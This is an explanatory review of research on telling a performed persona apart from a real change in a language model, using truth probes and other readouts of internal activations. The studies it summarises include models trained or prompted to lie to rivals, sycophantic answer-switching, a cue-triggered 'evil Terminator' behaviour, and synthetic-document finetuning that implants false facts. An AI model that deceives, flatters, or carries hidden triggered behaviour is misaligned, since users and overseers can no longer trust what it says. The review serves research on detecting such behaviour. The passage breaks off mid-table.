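# Telling a performed persona from a changed model using internal representations

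## Performing a persona and being changed by training

A large language model can write in the voice of almost any character. Its persona is the character it speaks as at a given moment, including that character's apparent beliefs, traits and values. Companies deliberately give their chat products a persona, usually a polite and helpful assistant. Models take on other personas when a user asks for one, when a long conversation drifts, or when someone trains them further. In each case the model's words change. Researchers study whether anything else changes, such as what the model internally treats as true or worth doing, by reading the numbers it computes while processing text and by testing how it behaves under questioning.

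In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models play historical figures, including Charles Darwin in 1882. One model playing Darwin stated that the luminiferous aether pervades all of space and carries light waves. Physicists believed this in Darwin's day but have since rejected it, and the models have learned the modern view. When the researchers replied that many experts disagree, the model backed down but stayed in character, saying that it was no physicist and regretted having spoken with such certainty.

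That reply is hard to interpret because a model that never held the claim would drop it easily, but so might the real Darwin, who was not a physicist. In a post about the work, Sturgeon and colleagues distinguish several things that "believing" a sentence could involve: saying it, defending it against follow-up questions, using it in further reasoning, and representing it internally as true. The model's Darwin stated the claim but failed to defend it, and we can't tell from the exchange whether the model used the claim in further reasoning or represented it internally as true.

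### Weights, activations and context

A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ are the tokens so far. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. Repeating these steps generates a whole conversation.

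A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. They are arranged in layers, and the model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for every token. Activations depend on both the weights and the text, so the same weights give different activations in different contexts. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activations that control a model's character traits. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true.

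A model can be made to answer as Charles Darwin through a system prompt, in-context learning or fine-tuning. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, and it can include a statement that the model is Darwin. In-context learning relies on examples or information in the context. Sturgeon and colleagues supplied questions and answers about a figure's life, without the name, and left the model to infer the character. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, such as a few hundred answers in Darwin's voice. Of these methods, only fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

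### What "changed" can mean

When people say that a persona has changed a model, they may mean any of three things. The model's outputs may differ, so that it writes about the aether instead of electromagnetic fields. Its internal state may differ while the persona's text is in the context, then return to normal in a new conversation. Or its weights may differ, in which case the change can carry over into new conversations, including ones unrelated to the persona.

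A model's outputs come from its activations, so a model that writes differently must have different activations somewhere. A prompt to write as Darwin, for example, must at least shift whatever encodes Victorian prose. Some activations may also encode whether the model judges a claim to be true, and the more useful question is whether those changed.

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so when a model prompted to play Darwin answers in character, only its temporary internal state is still in question. For a model fine-tuned to answer as Darwin, the outputs, the temporary state and the weights all need to be examined. Fine-tuning certainly changes the weights, but the new weights might encode a prose style, a different default character or a different account of physics.

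### What performance and real change predict

If the model is performing, it still computes that the aether claim is false but writes it anyway because the role calls for it. Alternatively, its view of the claim may have changed. The two hypotheses share some predictions and differ on others.

| Test | Performance | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in role | Asserts the aether | Asserts the aether |
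| Challenge and follow-up reasoning | Tends to retract the claim or fail to use it, though a thorough performance would hold on | Defends the claim and reasons from it |
| Internal reading of the claim | Stays among false statements | Moves towards true statements |
| Prompted persona, prompt removed | Returns to modern physics | Returns to modern physics |
| Trained persona, prompt removed | Returns to modern physics, unless training made the role a default | Keeps the aether, unless training tied the belief to the prompt |

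Answers in role are nearly useless for telling the hypotheses apart. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, a philosophical paper on deception by language models, call this the problem of Similarity, because an excellent role-player by definition behaves much like the agent it plays. They add that internal representations raise the same problem. An activation pattern for some belief could be the model's own belief or its representation of what the character believes, and it is not obvious how to tell which. A reading of the aether claim therefore needs a comparison. One candidate is the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, which is equally false today and which Darwin would also have rejected.

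Removing the prompt can't show whether a model was acting out a prompted persona or had sincerely adopted it while the prompt was in place. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so the old behaviour returns in either case. Only a measurement of the model's internal representations taken while the prompt is in place can distinguish the two.

The removal test is informative for trained personas, though its results can be hard to interpret either way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States has 38 states, though no prompt told it to. The change persisted without a prompt, but this doesn't show how deep it went. The model may have come to represent 38 as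 the right number, or it may have acquired a new default character that gives that answer.

A test can also make the opposite error and miss a trained change. *The persona selection model* also describes a model that researchers trained to answer like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year is 1984, when the first film takes place, the model behaves like the evil Terminator of that film. A test that didn't mention the year would have found nothing wrong. Because a trained change can appear only in response to a particular cue, a clean result after removing one prompt shows little about how the model behaves under other prompts. Sturgeon and colleagues evaluated their fine-tuned historical characters with the persona prompt still in place, so their measurements describe the model while it is performing the role.

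### What a persona is

The table assumes that the model has a view of its own that the role covers up. Several positions on personas differ on whether it has one.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model is a simulator that can produce any number of characters, which they call simulacra, and never fully commits to one. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chat model to think of an object, asks it questions, gives up, and has it reveal the object. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, which could not happen if it had picked one at the start. They note that having the model write down its choice in a hidden monologue would fix this. In their view, the characters can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none, and it is "role-play all the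 way down", with no true voice underneath.

If they are right, a model does not literally believe in the aether, or even that Paris is the capital of France. Internal measurement can still be useful. Shanahan and colleagues themselves speak of facts that a model's weights may encode, and researchers can measure whether a Darwin prompt disturbs the encoding of a fact without calling that encoding a belief.

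Marks and colleagues, at the AI developer Anthropic, hold a related view but make more claims about the mechanism. In their view, pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, teaches it a distribution over personas. Post-training, which turns the result into a product, updates that distribution much as evidence updates a set of hypotheses. Each training example pairs an input $x$ with a response $y$. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer $x$ with $y$ gain weight, and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, which the context of a given conversation narrows further. They think it is sensible to say that the Assistant has beliefs and values in the way a character in a novel does, but they are wary of saying the same of the underlying model.

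On the view that a language model plays characters, prompting and fine-tuning both change which character it is likely to play, but they differ in how long the change lasts. Fine-tuning a model to speak as Darwin could therefore change its weights permanently and still only change which character it plays. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model has any agency apart from its characters. At one extreme, it has its own agency and plays the Assistant for its own ends. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

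The philosopher David Chalmers resists describing the Assistant as role-play. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent" tied to the thread of a conversation. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of someone with the belief. The definition is deliberately broad, and Chalmers accepts that it covers a robot vacuum cleaner with a map. In a later Twitter exchange, quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, Chalmers wrote: "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." To realise a character is to have its mental states, at least in the quasi sense. Berger and Dung explain that the difference between role-playing a character and realising it depends on how sticky the character is. If a model never drops a character, calling it role-play adds no predictions to those we would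 make by calling it real. It remains an open question how sticky a character must be to count as realised.

This fits the Darwin case fairly well. The model is playing a role if one more instruction would make it drop Darwin, but not if Darwin turned up in every conversation. Jack Lindsey, a proponent of persona selection, pressed Chalmers on a harder case, in which a model fills in John F. Kennedy's line in a transcript and gives 1917 as his year of birth. It seems odd to say that the model thereby realises Kennedy. A blog post, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), makes a different objection. It argues that if one prompt to play a villain inverts a model's quasi-beliefs, then "quasi-belief" describes a prediction about the context rather than a psychological state. That seems right about villains played on request, but the objection is weaker against dispositions that survive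 many prompts. The post allows that a few of these exist, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare.

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* argues that a persona is a model's theory of itself, and that some theories are better than others. A model that thinks it is Kennedy cannot telephone Jacqueline, and it is fluent in every common programming language, which Kennedy was not. If it thinks it is an AI assistant, it finds the users, code interpreters and memory files it expects. Training in which the model acts and sees the results should therefore favour the Assistant persona over Kennedy. The essay guesses that a model told it was Kennedy and then trained on large amounts of coding would not end up thinking of itself as a 1960s president, but this is not an experimental result.

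The same essay describes an imagined man who used to know he was Joe Smith and now believes he is Jesus. His brain would presumably represent tables, streets and other people much as before. The change would be in what "self" refers to, plus some machinery for explaining away the surprises his new belief produces. If models are like that, a change of identity could leave most internal representations as they were, and an investigator who checked only those would miss the change.

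Not everyone locates the character inside the model. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, compare a chat with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which two friends play a queen and a bard. They argue that the two players' minds explain the game better than four minds would, so the queen and the bard have none of their own. In a conversation with a language model, however, they think an efficient explanation does need the character's beliefs and desires, and that these arise between user and model. If so, the model's activations would show only the model's side of the character. *Fictionalism about Personas* instead treats personas as fictional characters that a model generates, partly because it finds no way for training to produce the mental states that realism about personas requires.

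Berger and Dung propose a test that could advance this dispute. It checks whether the content of a model's most belief-like internal states changes with the active character. If all of them change, the model probably only simulates believers, but if some stay the same across characters, then not everything is role-play. By this standard, a "shallow" Darwin is a problem for Shanahan and colleagues' view. When a prompt changes the model's words but not its internal representation of whether the aether exists, as Sturgeon and colleagues mostly found for prompted characters, something in the model does not belong to the character. That something may or may not count as a belief, and Berger and Dung cite other work in which a truth-tracking direction does change with the character.

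### Belief as a working term

Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for three measurements: a truth probe's output, how often the model defends a claim under challenge, and how far it reasons from that claim. They base this usage on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of treating a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so predicts what it will do. This usage does not imply that the model has an inner life.

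A system built to predict text may encode which sentences are true without believing any of them, so a sceptic can accept every measurement and still deny that the model has beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, proposes four conditions that a representation should meet to count as a belief. It should be accurate about things the model is in a position to know, and coherent, so that a claim and its negation do not both come out true. It should also be uniform, working the same way across subjects, and the model should actually use it in producing its output. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Use seems the most important condition for personas, because an internal representation of the aether claim as false means little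 if it doesn't affect what the model does.

Herrmann and Levinstein also point out that many accounts of belief require no internal representation. On those accounts, a model could believe in the aether through its dispositions alone, and a probe that found no representation of the belief would not show that the model lacked it.

### Beliefs and values

Beliefs are about what is true, while values are about what is worth doing. Whether the aether exists is a question of belief. When a model becomes hostile after training on harmful examples, the question is whether its values have changed. Its factual beliefs may or may not have changed as well.

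A prompt can make a model perform a persona without changing what the model learned in training. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chat model that someone has maliciously prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth, while its weights encode the true prices. The deception depends on that accurate information. A truth probe would classify claims about the prices the same way before and after the prompt.

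Factual claims and value judgements also mix, sometimes within one sentence. One of the harmfully fine-tuned models that Sturgeon and colleagues tested called Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities a reasonable decision with no harmful consequences. "No harmful consequences" is a false statement of fact, while "reasonable" is mostly a value judgement. If the internal reading for the whole sentence moves towards "true", it is hard to tell which part caused the change. Researchers can label thousands of factual statements and train a probe on them because nearly everyone accepts the answers. There are no such agreed answers about what is worth doing, so a probe for values has to learn from something else, such as which tasks a model chooses or which character it is playing.

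## How a truth probe reads a model's representation of a claim

Factual claims have agreed answers, and researchers have used these to build a fairly standard method. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a model's activations separate true statements from false ones along a roughly straight line. Anyone who finds that line can test a new statement, such as Darwin's claim about the aether, by checking whether its activations fall toward the true end or the false end. Several later truth probes, including the one Sturgeon and colleagues applied to historical characters, reuse Marks and Tegmark's statements. Much of the work since then is about how such readings can mislead.

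### Training and testing the probe

Sturgeon and colleagues started with 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection, which includes simple claims about which country a city is in. They ran each statement through the model and recorded the activations at one layer for the statement's last token. In Llama 3.3 70B, the open-weight model from Meta that they mainly studied, this gives 8,192 numbers per statement. They then fitted a logistic regression, which assigns each statement $x$ a score:

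$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations, with each activation rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one across the training statements. Fitting the probe sets the coefficients $w$, one per activation, and the offset $b$. The vector $w$ is the truth direction. The probe classifies a statement as true when its score is positive.

With 8,192 coefficients and only 1,600 statements, some direction will separate almost any labelling, even a random one. The fit therefore includes a penalty on large coefficients, known as regularisation. It minimises

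$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s(x_i)}\right)$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one. The sum grows when statements land on the wrong side. A small $C$ gives the penalty more influence, and Sturgeon and colleagues set it to 0.01.

The probe then has to work on topics it was not trained on, since a probe trained only on cities might have learned something about geography. Sturgeon and colleagues trained on all but one of their four datasets, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. They measured success by AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means a fully reversed ranking. The average AUC was 0.852 at layer 30 of Llama and 0.700 at layer 32. The same kind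 of probe correctly classified about 96% of new statements from the datasets it was trained on. Unfamiliar topics are harder, and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still describes transfer between datasets as a challenge.

### From a raw score to calibrated lift

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, and a prompt or further training can shift all of a model's scores together. To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues put the scores on a common scale:

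$$c(x) = \frac{s(x) - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

To set the scale, the probe scores statements whose truth is known in the model under study. The mean score of the false statements becomes 0, and the mean score of the true ones becomes 1. Calibrated lift is a claim's score on this scale after an intervention minus its score before.

The following numbers are invented:

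| | Mean of false statements | Mean of true statements | Raw score of the claim | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2 | 3 | −1 | 0.20 |
| After training | −1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

Before training, the claim scores 1 point above the false mean, and the true and false means are 5 points apart, which gives a calibrated score of 0.20. After training, the claim is still 1 point above the false mean, but the means are only 4 points apart, which gives 0.25. The raw score rose by 0.5, but the calibrated lift is only 0.05 because the average false statement also rose by 0.5. Even that 0.05 comes from the two means moving closer together, since the claim did not pull away from other falsehoods. A small lift is therefore hard to interpret without the two means or a matched set of false claims that the persona would also reject.

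*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) points out that probe scores, even when calibrated, are not degrees of belief. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model is unsure about a claim, or that the probe is bad at telling true from false for claims of that kind.

### Layer, token and turn

Researchers have probed Llama 3.3 70B at different layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses layer 33 because probes there transferred best between kinds of truth. Sturgeon and colleagues reported results at layers 30 and 56. They trained their probe on bare statements but scored statements inside the chat template, the markers that show a chat model whose turn it is. When they tested the probe on chat-formatted statements, it ranked true above false with an AUC of 0.92 at Llama's layer 56 and 0.99 at layer 24 of the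 smaller Qwen 3 8B, but it did no better than chance at Llama's layers 24 to 30. The layer that worked best on bare text was therefore useless for chat text, so their results at layer 30 deserve less weight than those at layer 56.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a second team, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), found that format greatly affected how well a truth probe worked on the same Llama model. They had three models play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer, and collected 8,916 answers, half in character and half from the ordinary assistant. A probe trained on bare statements separated Llama's true answers from its false ones with an AUC of 0.628. When they trained the probe on the same statements placed in the assistant's turn, and took the reading at the marker that ends the turn, the AUC rose to 0.899.

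Whether the statement is in the user's turn or the assistant's also affects what the probe measures. Sturgeon and colleagues put it in the user's turn, so the probe measures the model's reaction to something it has been told. Von Klinski and colleagues object that this does not show whether the model would make the statement itself. In the assistant's turn, the aether claim is something the character has just said. This is closer to what we want to know about a persona, but the result may then reflect how well the answer fits the role. When Sturgeon and colleagues rescored their statements in the assistant's turn, their results did not change significantly.

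Probes usually read the last token, on the assumption that the model's judgment of the claim is represented there. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad question this assumption. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be judged true or false before the word "Latvia", yet they found that ordinary probes confidently classify words such as "the" and "city" as true or false. Ying and colleagues average over all the tokens of an answer instead of using only the last.

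### Frozen and retrained probes

Fine-tuning can rotate a model's truth direction. Researchers can apply the original probe unchanged (a frozen probe) or fit a new one (a retrained probe) on the altered model's activations for the same labelled statements. Sturgeon and colleagues use the frozen probe for prompts and in-context learning, and retrained probes for fine-tuned models.

They also compared the frozen and retrained probes on 30 models, each fine-tuned to play a different persona, scoring 14,400 statements with both probes on both the original and the fine-tuned model. The original model's average raw score under the frozen probe was −0.891. Fine-tuning the model lowered it to −1.242, and swapping in a retrained probe on the original model lowered it slightly more, to −1.317. The order of the statements hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.99 for the model playing Darwin,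 so the difference was mostly an offset, which calibration removes.

Sometimes the order of the probe's scores changes too. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If a probe is trained only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so the training data can't show which one the probe has learned. Jayabahu tried 14 versions of the prompt on one Llama model without changing its weights. Probes retrained for each version had AUCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Someone who had only the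 retrained probe might have concluded that the prompt had reversed the model's representation of truth.

Training on both kinds of conversation mostly solved the problem. In a Gemma model that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, the probe's AUC rose from 0.006 to 1.000. But the bit was written in the prompt, so the probe may have detected a stored copy of it. Frozen probes can also fail. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the AUC of a direction frozen on the simpler game fell to 0.282, while probes retrained on the new task reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both frozen and retrained results.

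A frozen probe shows whether the claim about Darwin's aether has moved along the direction that marked truth in the original model. A probe retrained on the altered model shows where the claim now falls relative to modern facts. But because the retrained probe learns from modern labels, it will find a direction that fits them if one exists, even if the model no longer relies on that direction. If the claim's score rises on both probes, neither drift in the model nor refitting the probe is likely to explain the rise.

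Freezing a probe can also help within one conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) fits a probe at the first turn and tracks its reading after the user speaks again. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measures how much the vector between a statement's true and false versions changes in direction and length when someone adds context. Such checks are needed because a probe's readings can invert during a conversation.

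### Likelihood, compliance and truth

In ordinary training data, the true statement is usually also the more likely text and the answer a well-behaved assistant would give. A probe could learn any of these properties and pass the usual tests. Von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets that set truth against a rival property:

- For likelihood, the prompt contains examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, so that a wrong answer becomes the more probable continuation.
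- For a character's belief, the prompt describes someone who privately holds a false belief, for instance that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for the answer in square brackets. The wrong answer comes in square brackets and the right one doesn't.

True and false answers shared the same persona prompt, because otherwise a probe could tell them apart by the prompt alone. The probes were tested on Llama 3.3 70B and scored by AUC.

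| Test | Truth probe, bare statements | Truth probe, chat format | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers under the persona prompt | 0.607 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Truth against likelihood | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Truth against a character's belief | 0.621 | 0.791 | 1.000 |
| Truth against compliance | 0.070 | 0.105 | 1.000 |

Likelihood, the confound that researchers mention most often, did little harm to the two ordinary truth probes. Compliance with instructions nearly reversed them, and they rated the wrong answer in the right format as truer than the right answer in the wrong format. This is a serious problem for work on personas, because a persona prompt is an instruction, and a model that asserts the aether exists may be complying with it. Sturgeon and colleagues' set-up is probably less affected, because it puts the statement in the user's turn, where it is not the model's answer,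 but nobody has run the compliance test on it.

The new probe in the last column differs from the chat-format probe mainly in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues added a third topic, the symbols of chemical elements. They also added yes/no questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer, so that truth no longer coincides with compliance or likelihood. Because they designed the probe with these confounds in mind, its 0.976 on persona answers is better evidence than its perfect scores on the confound tests. There must still be other confounds, because on Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers were given under the persona prompt.

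### How general a truth direction is

Some studies find one truth direction that works across topics, and others find that each topic has its own. Ying and colleagues propose that a single model has both kinds, along with directions that work for several topics but not all. They tested this on five kinds of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical, logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical. The first four had about 600 true and 600 false statements each, and the ethical set had 4,000 short descriptions of actions.

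Within each kind, the probes had AUCs above 0.95, and a probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. The probes failed on two sets of lies, with AUCs of about 0.55. One set consisted of sycophantic answers. The model first answered a multiple-choice science question on its own, then saw it again with a biography of an expert user, such as a physics professor, who named a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, Ying and colleagues counted this as a lie and paired it with a case in which the user preferred the model's original answer. For the other set, they asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the user's expectations and counted as the lie.

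A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each one, including both sets of lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. In the sycophancy domain, though, the expert may have persuaded the model. The model would then represent the new answer as true, and even a perfect truth probe would score at chance. The joint probe shows that the activations differ when a model gives way to a user, but that difference may not mean the model represents the answer as false. Under either reading, a truth probe trained on plain facts can't be trusted to catch a model that is only pretending to agree.

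Post-training seems to make the failure worse. Probes trained on all five kinds of truth except the ethical one reached an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the pre-trained versions of Llama's 70B and 8B models. In the post-trained versions, they reached only 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B.

Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly which probes would transfer from the geometry of their directions. The usual measure of similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which treats all 8,192 dimensions alike. They used a version that weights each dimension by how much the activations vary along it:

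$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test data. This measure, the Mahalanobis cosine, explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of probes, even pairs that transferred almost perfectly.

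### What is true and what a speaker would say

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2024) offered an early explanation of why truth probes work, even though nobody labels a model's training text as true or false. Joshi and colleagues suggested that truthful writers resemble one another in style and in the facts they accept, and that a model learns to recognise this type of writer. Using a model's activations as it read a question, before it answered, they could predict whether the answer would be truthful somewhat better than chance, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 65%. Fine-tuning on true answers raised the share of truthful answers to factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. If they are right, a "truth direction" is partly a direction for a kind of speaker, and we would expect it to move when the model takes on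 a different speaker's voice.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested a version of this worry. They trained a probe to separate false claims that a historical character would have believed from false claims the character would have rejected. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. They take this as evidence that endorsement and truth are separate properties in the model. The cosine is weak support, because Ying and colleagues often found ordinary cosines near zero between probes that agree. The truth probe's scores are more convincing. It gave an average of +0.41 to claims that were both true and accepted in the character's time, −1.10 to the era's false beliefs, and −0.97 to falsehoods the character would have rejected. If it were tracking endorsement, it should have scored the era's false beliefs well above the other falsehoods.

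Coherence with a body of text is harder to separate from truth. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence, and results on fiction suggest that the concern is justified. A probe trained on facts about the world also classifies Frodo's journey to Mordor as true. Such a probe may be detecting whether a sentence agrees with its source, and the aether claim agrees with Victorian physics. Von Klinski and colleagues' improved probe also had the most trouble with fictional characters, such as a wizard from Harry Potter. A lift on the aether claim is still informative, but it could mean that the model now associates the claim with a different source, without any change in what it represents as true about light.

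### Claims that are neither true nor false to the model

A two-class probe has to label every statement true or false, even one the model knows nothing about. To test how probes handle such statements, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote sentences about invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. They mixed these with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and tested probes on 16 open models. Ordinary two-class probes often confidently classified the invented sentences as true or false, even when an added procedure let them abstain.

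Their alternative, sAwMIL, has three classes: true, false and neither. It uses every token of a sentence and learns which ones carry the signal. It transferred better to new topics than the two-class probes did. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not opposites, whereas they would be if truth were a single scale. This matters in persona research when a claim's calibrated score rises from near 0 towards the middle. The model may have moved halfway towards representing the claim as true, or it may have stopped representing it as false without representing it as true. A two-class probe gives the same reading in both cases.

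A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Researchers test for this by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations and checking whether the output changes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that sAwMIL's direction for "true" had a larger effect on correct answers than a standard two-class direction. In Ying and colleagues' experiments on the 8B Llama model, directions specific to one domain slightly widened the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly narrowed it. Jayabahu's direction read the secret bit perfectly, but steering the lying Gemma model with it made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful. The directions that detect truth across the widest range of claims may therefore be poor evidence about what drives a model's answers.

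### Readouts that need no truth labels

The methods so far all learn from statements that people have labelled. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no labels. It makes two versions of each statement, one with "True" added and one with "False", and looks for a direction along which the two versions get consistent, opposite scores. It was meant to find what the model treats as true rather than what people treat as true. But many properties of text come in opposite pairs, and consistency under negation alone isn't enough to distinguish truth from the opinion of a character in the text.

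A newer instrument turns activations into words. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in the activations at one token alters the final layer's activations there and at later tokens, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

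The Jacobian lens multiplies a mid-layer activation by $J_\ell$ to translate it into the final layer's terms. The model's output step then turns the result into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, skips the translation and gives unreadable results in earlier layers. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the Jacobian lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. They also found that a chat model playing a character other than Claude internally flags its answers as fictional, which a truth probe could not have shown because it returns only one number.

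In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) use the lens to study belief by measuring how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appear in the middle layers while a model writes about a claim. They take the lens from the original model and apply it unchanged to the altered ones, as with a frozen probe. In the original model, the measure rose well above its usual level when the prompt contained a false fact, as it should. A low value is harder to interpret, because a model could represent a claim as false in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

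The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is largely noise in the first third of the layers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, calls the lens a useful approximation that will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. A reader's comment on the review describes using the lens to detect when a model was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple classifier that counts words in the transcript scored 0.690, a margin too small to pass the test the reader had set in advance.

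## False facts given in a prompt and false facts trained in

Most of the false claims discussed so far belonged to a character. Researchers can also give a model a false fact with no character attached, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, by stating it in a system prompt or training it into the weights. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used both methods with the same 24 false facts in *Believe It or Not*. A truth probe gave similar readings for facts that the models treated very differently when challenged.

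### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pre-training. They measure it in three ways.

Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that never mention it. For the cake fact, the model writes code for a smart oven in one test and answers a question about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries in another. In a third, it makes a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation built up from guesses, of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. An oven's temperature affects how long it lasts, so a model that has absorbed the fact should use it when estimating the budget.

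Robustness is whether the model keeps the fact under scrutiny. For example, the researchers ask the model to find the errors in a text that recommends 450°F, or have a second model argue against that temperature for four turns. They measure internal representation by checking whether a truth probe classifies the 450°F claim as true.

Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The researchers discarded ambiguous answers, so the behavioural scores exclude them.

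### Prompts, direct edits and synthetic documents

For each false fact, Slocum and colleagues started with several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. The description settles questions that the false statement alone leaves open, such as whether the length of the year would change if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, or whether some other mechanism would keep it the same. They then tried three ways of getting the fact into a model.

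For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best.

For direct editing, the researchers used AlphaEdit, which treats part of a layer as a store linking subjects to facts about them. It finds the activations for a subject, such as the ideal temperature for baking a cake, and alters the weights so that those activations lead to "450°F" instead of "350°F". To protect other knowledge, it restricts the change to directions that activations from a large set of reference texts don't use. AlphaEdit needs short sentences that swap one object for another, so they had to break each description into many edits.

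Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model on text that presupposes the fact. It has four steps:

1. A language model lists types of document that could mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles, and then proposes specific documents of each type.
2. It writes the documents, about 500 tokens each, and revises them to agree with the description.
3. The researchers put a short marker in front of each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
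4. They train a chat model to predict the text of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages, as in pre-training, but not to predict the marker.

The marker and the web pages stop the model from bringing up cakes in unrelated conversations. The documents are not chats, so the training never shows the assistant asserting the fact. If the model later asserts the fact as an assistant, it has carried that fact over from a different kind of text.

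The variety of the documents mattered a lot. When Slocum and colleagues replaced them with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect reasoning, so direct questions are a poor test of how deeply a belief is implanted. The size of the weight change is also a poor test, because even the smallest update they tried, of rank one, implanted beliefs strongly after ten passes through the documents.

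### Use, scrutiny and debate

The main experiment implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts had four levels of plausibility, two of which depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
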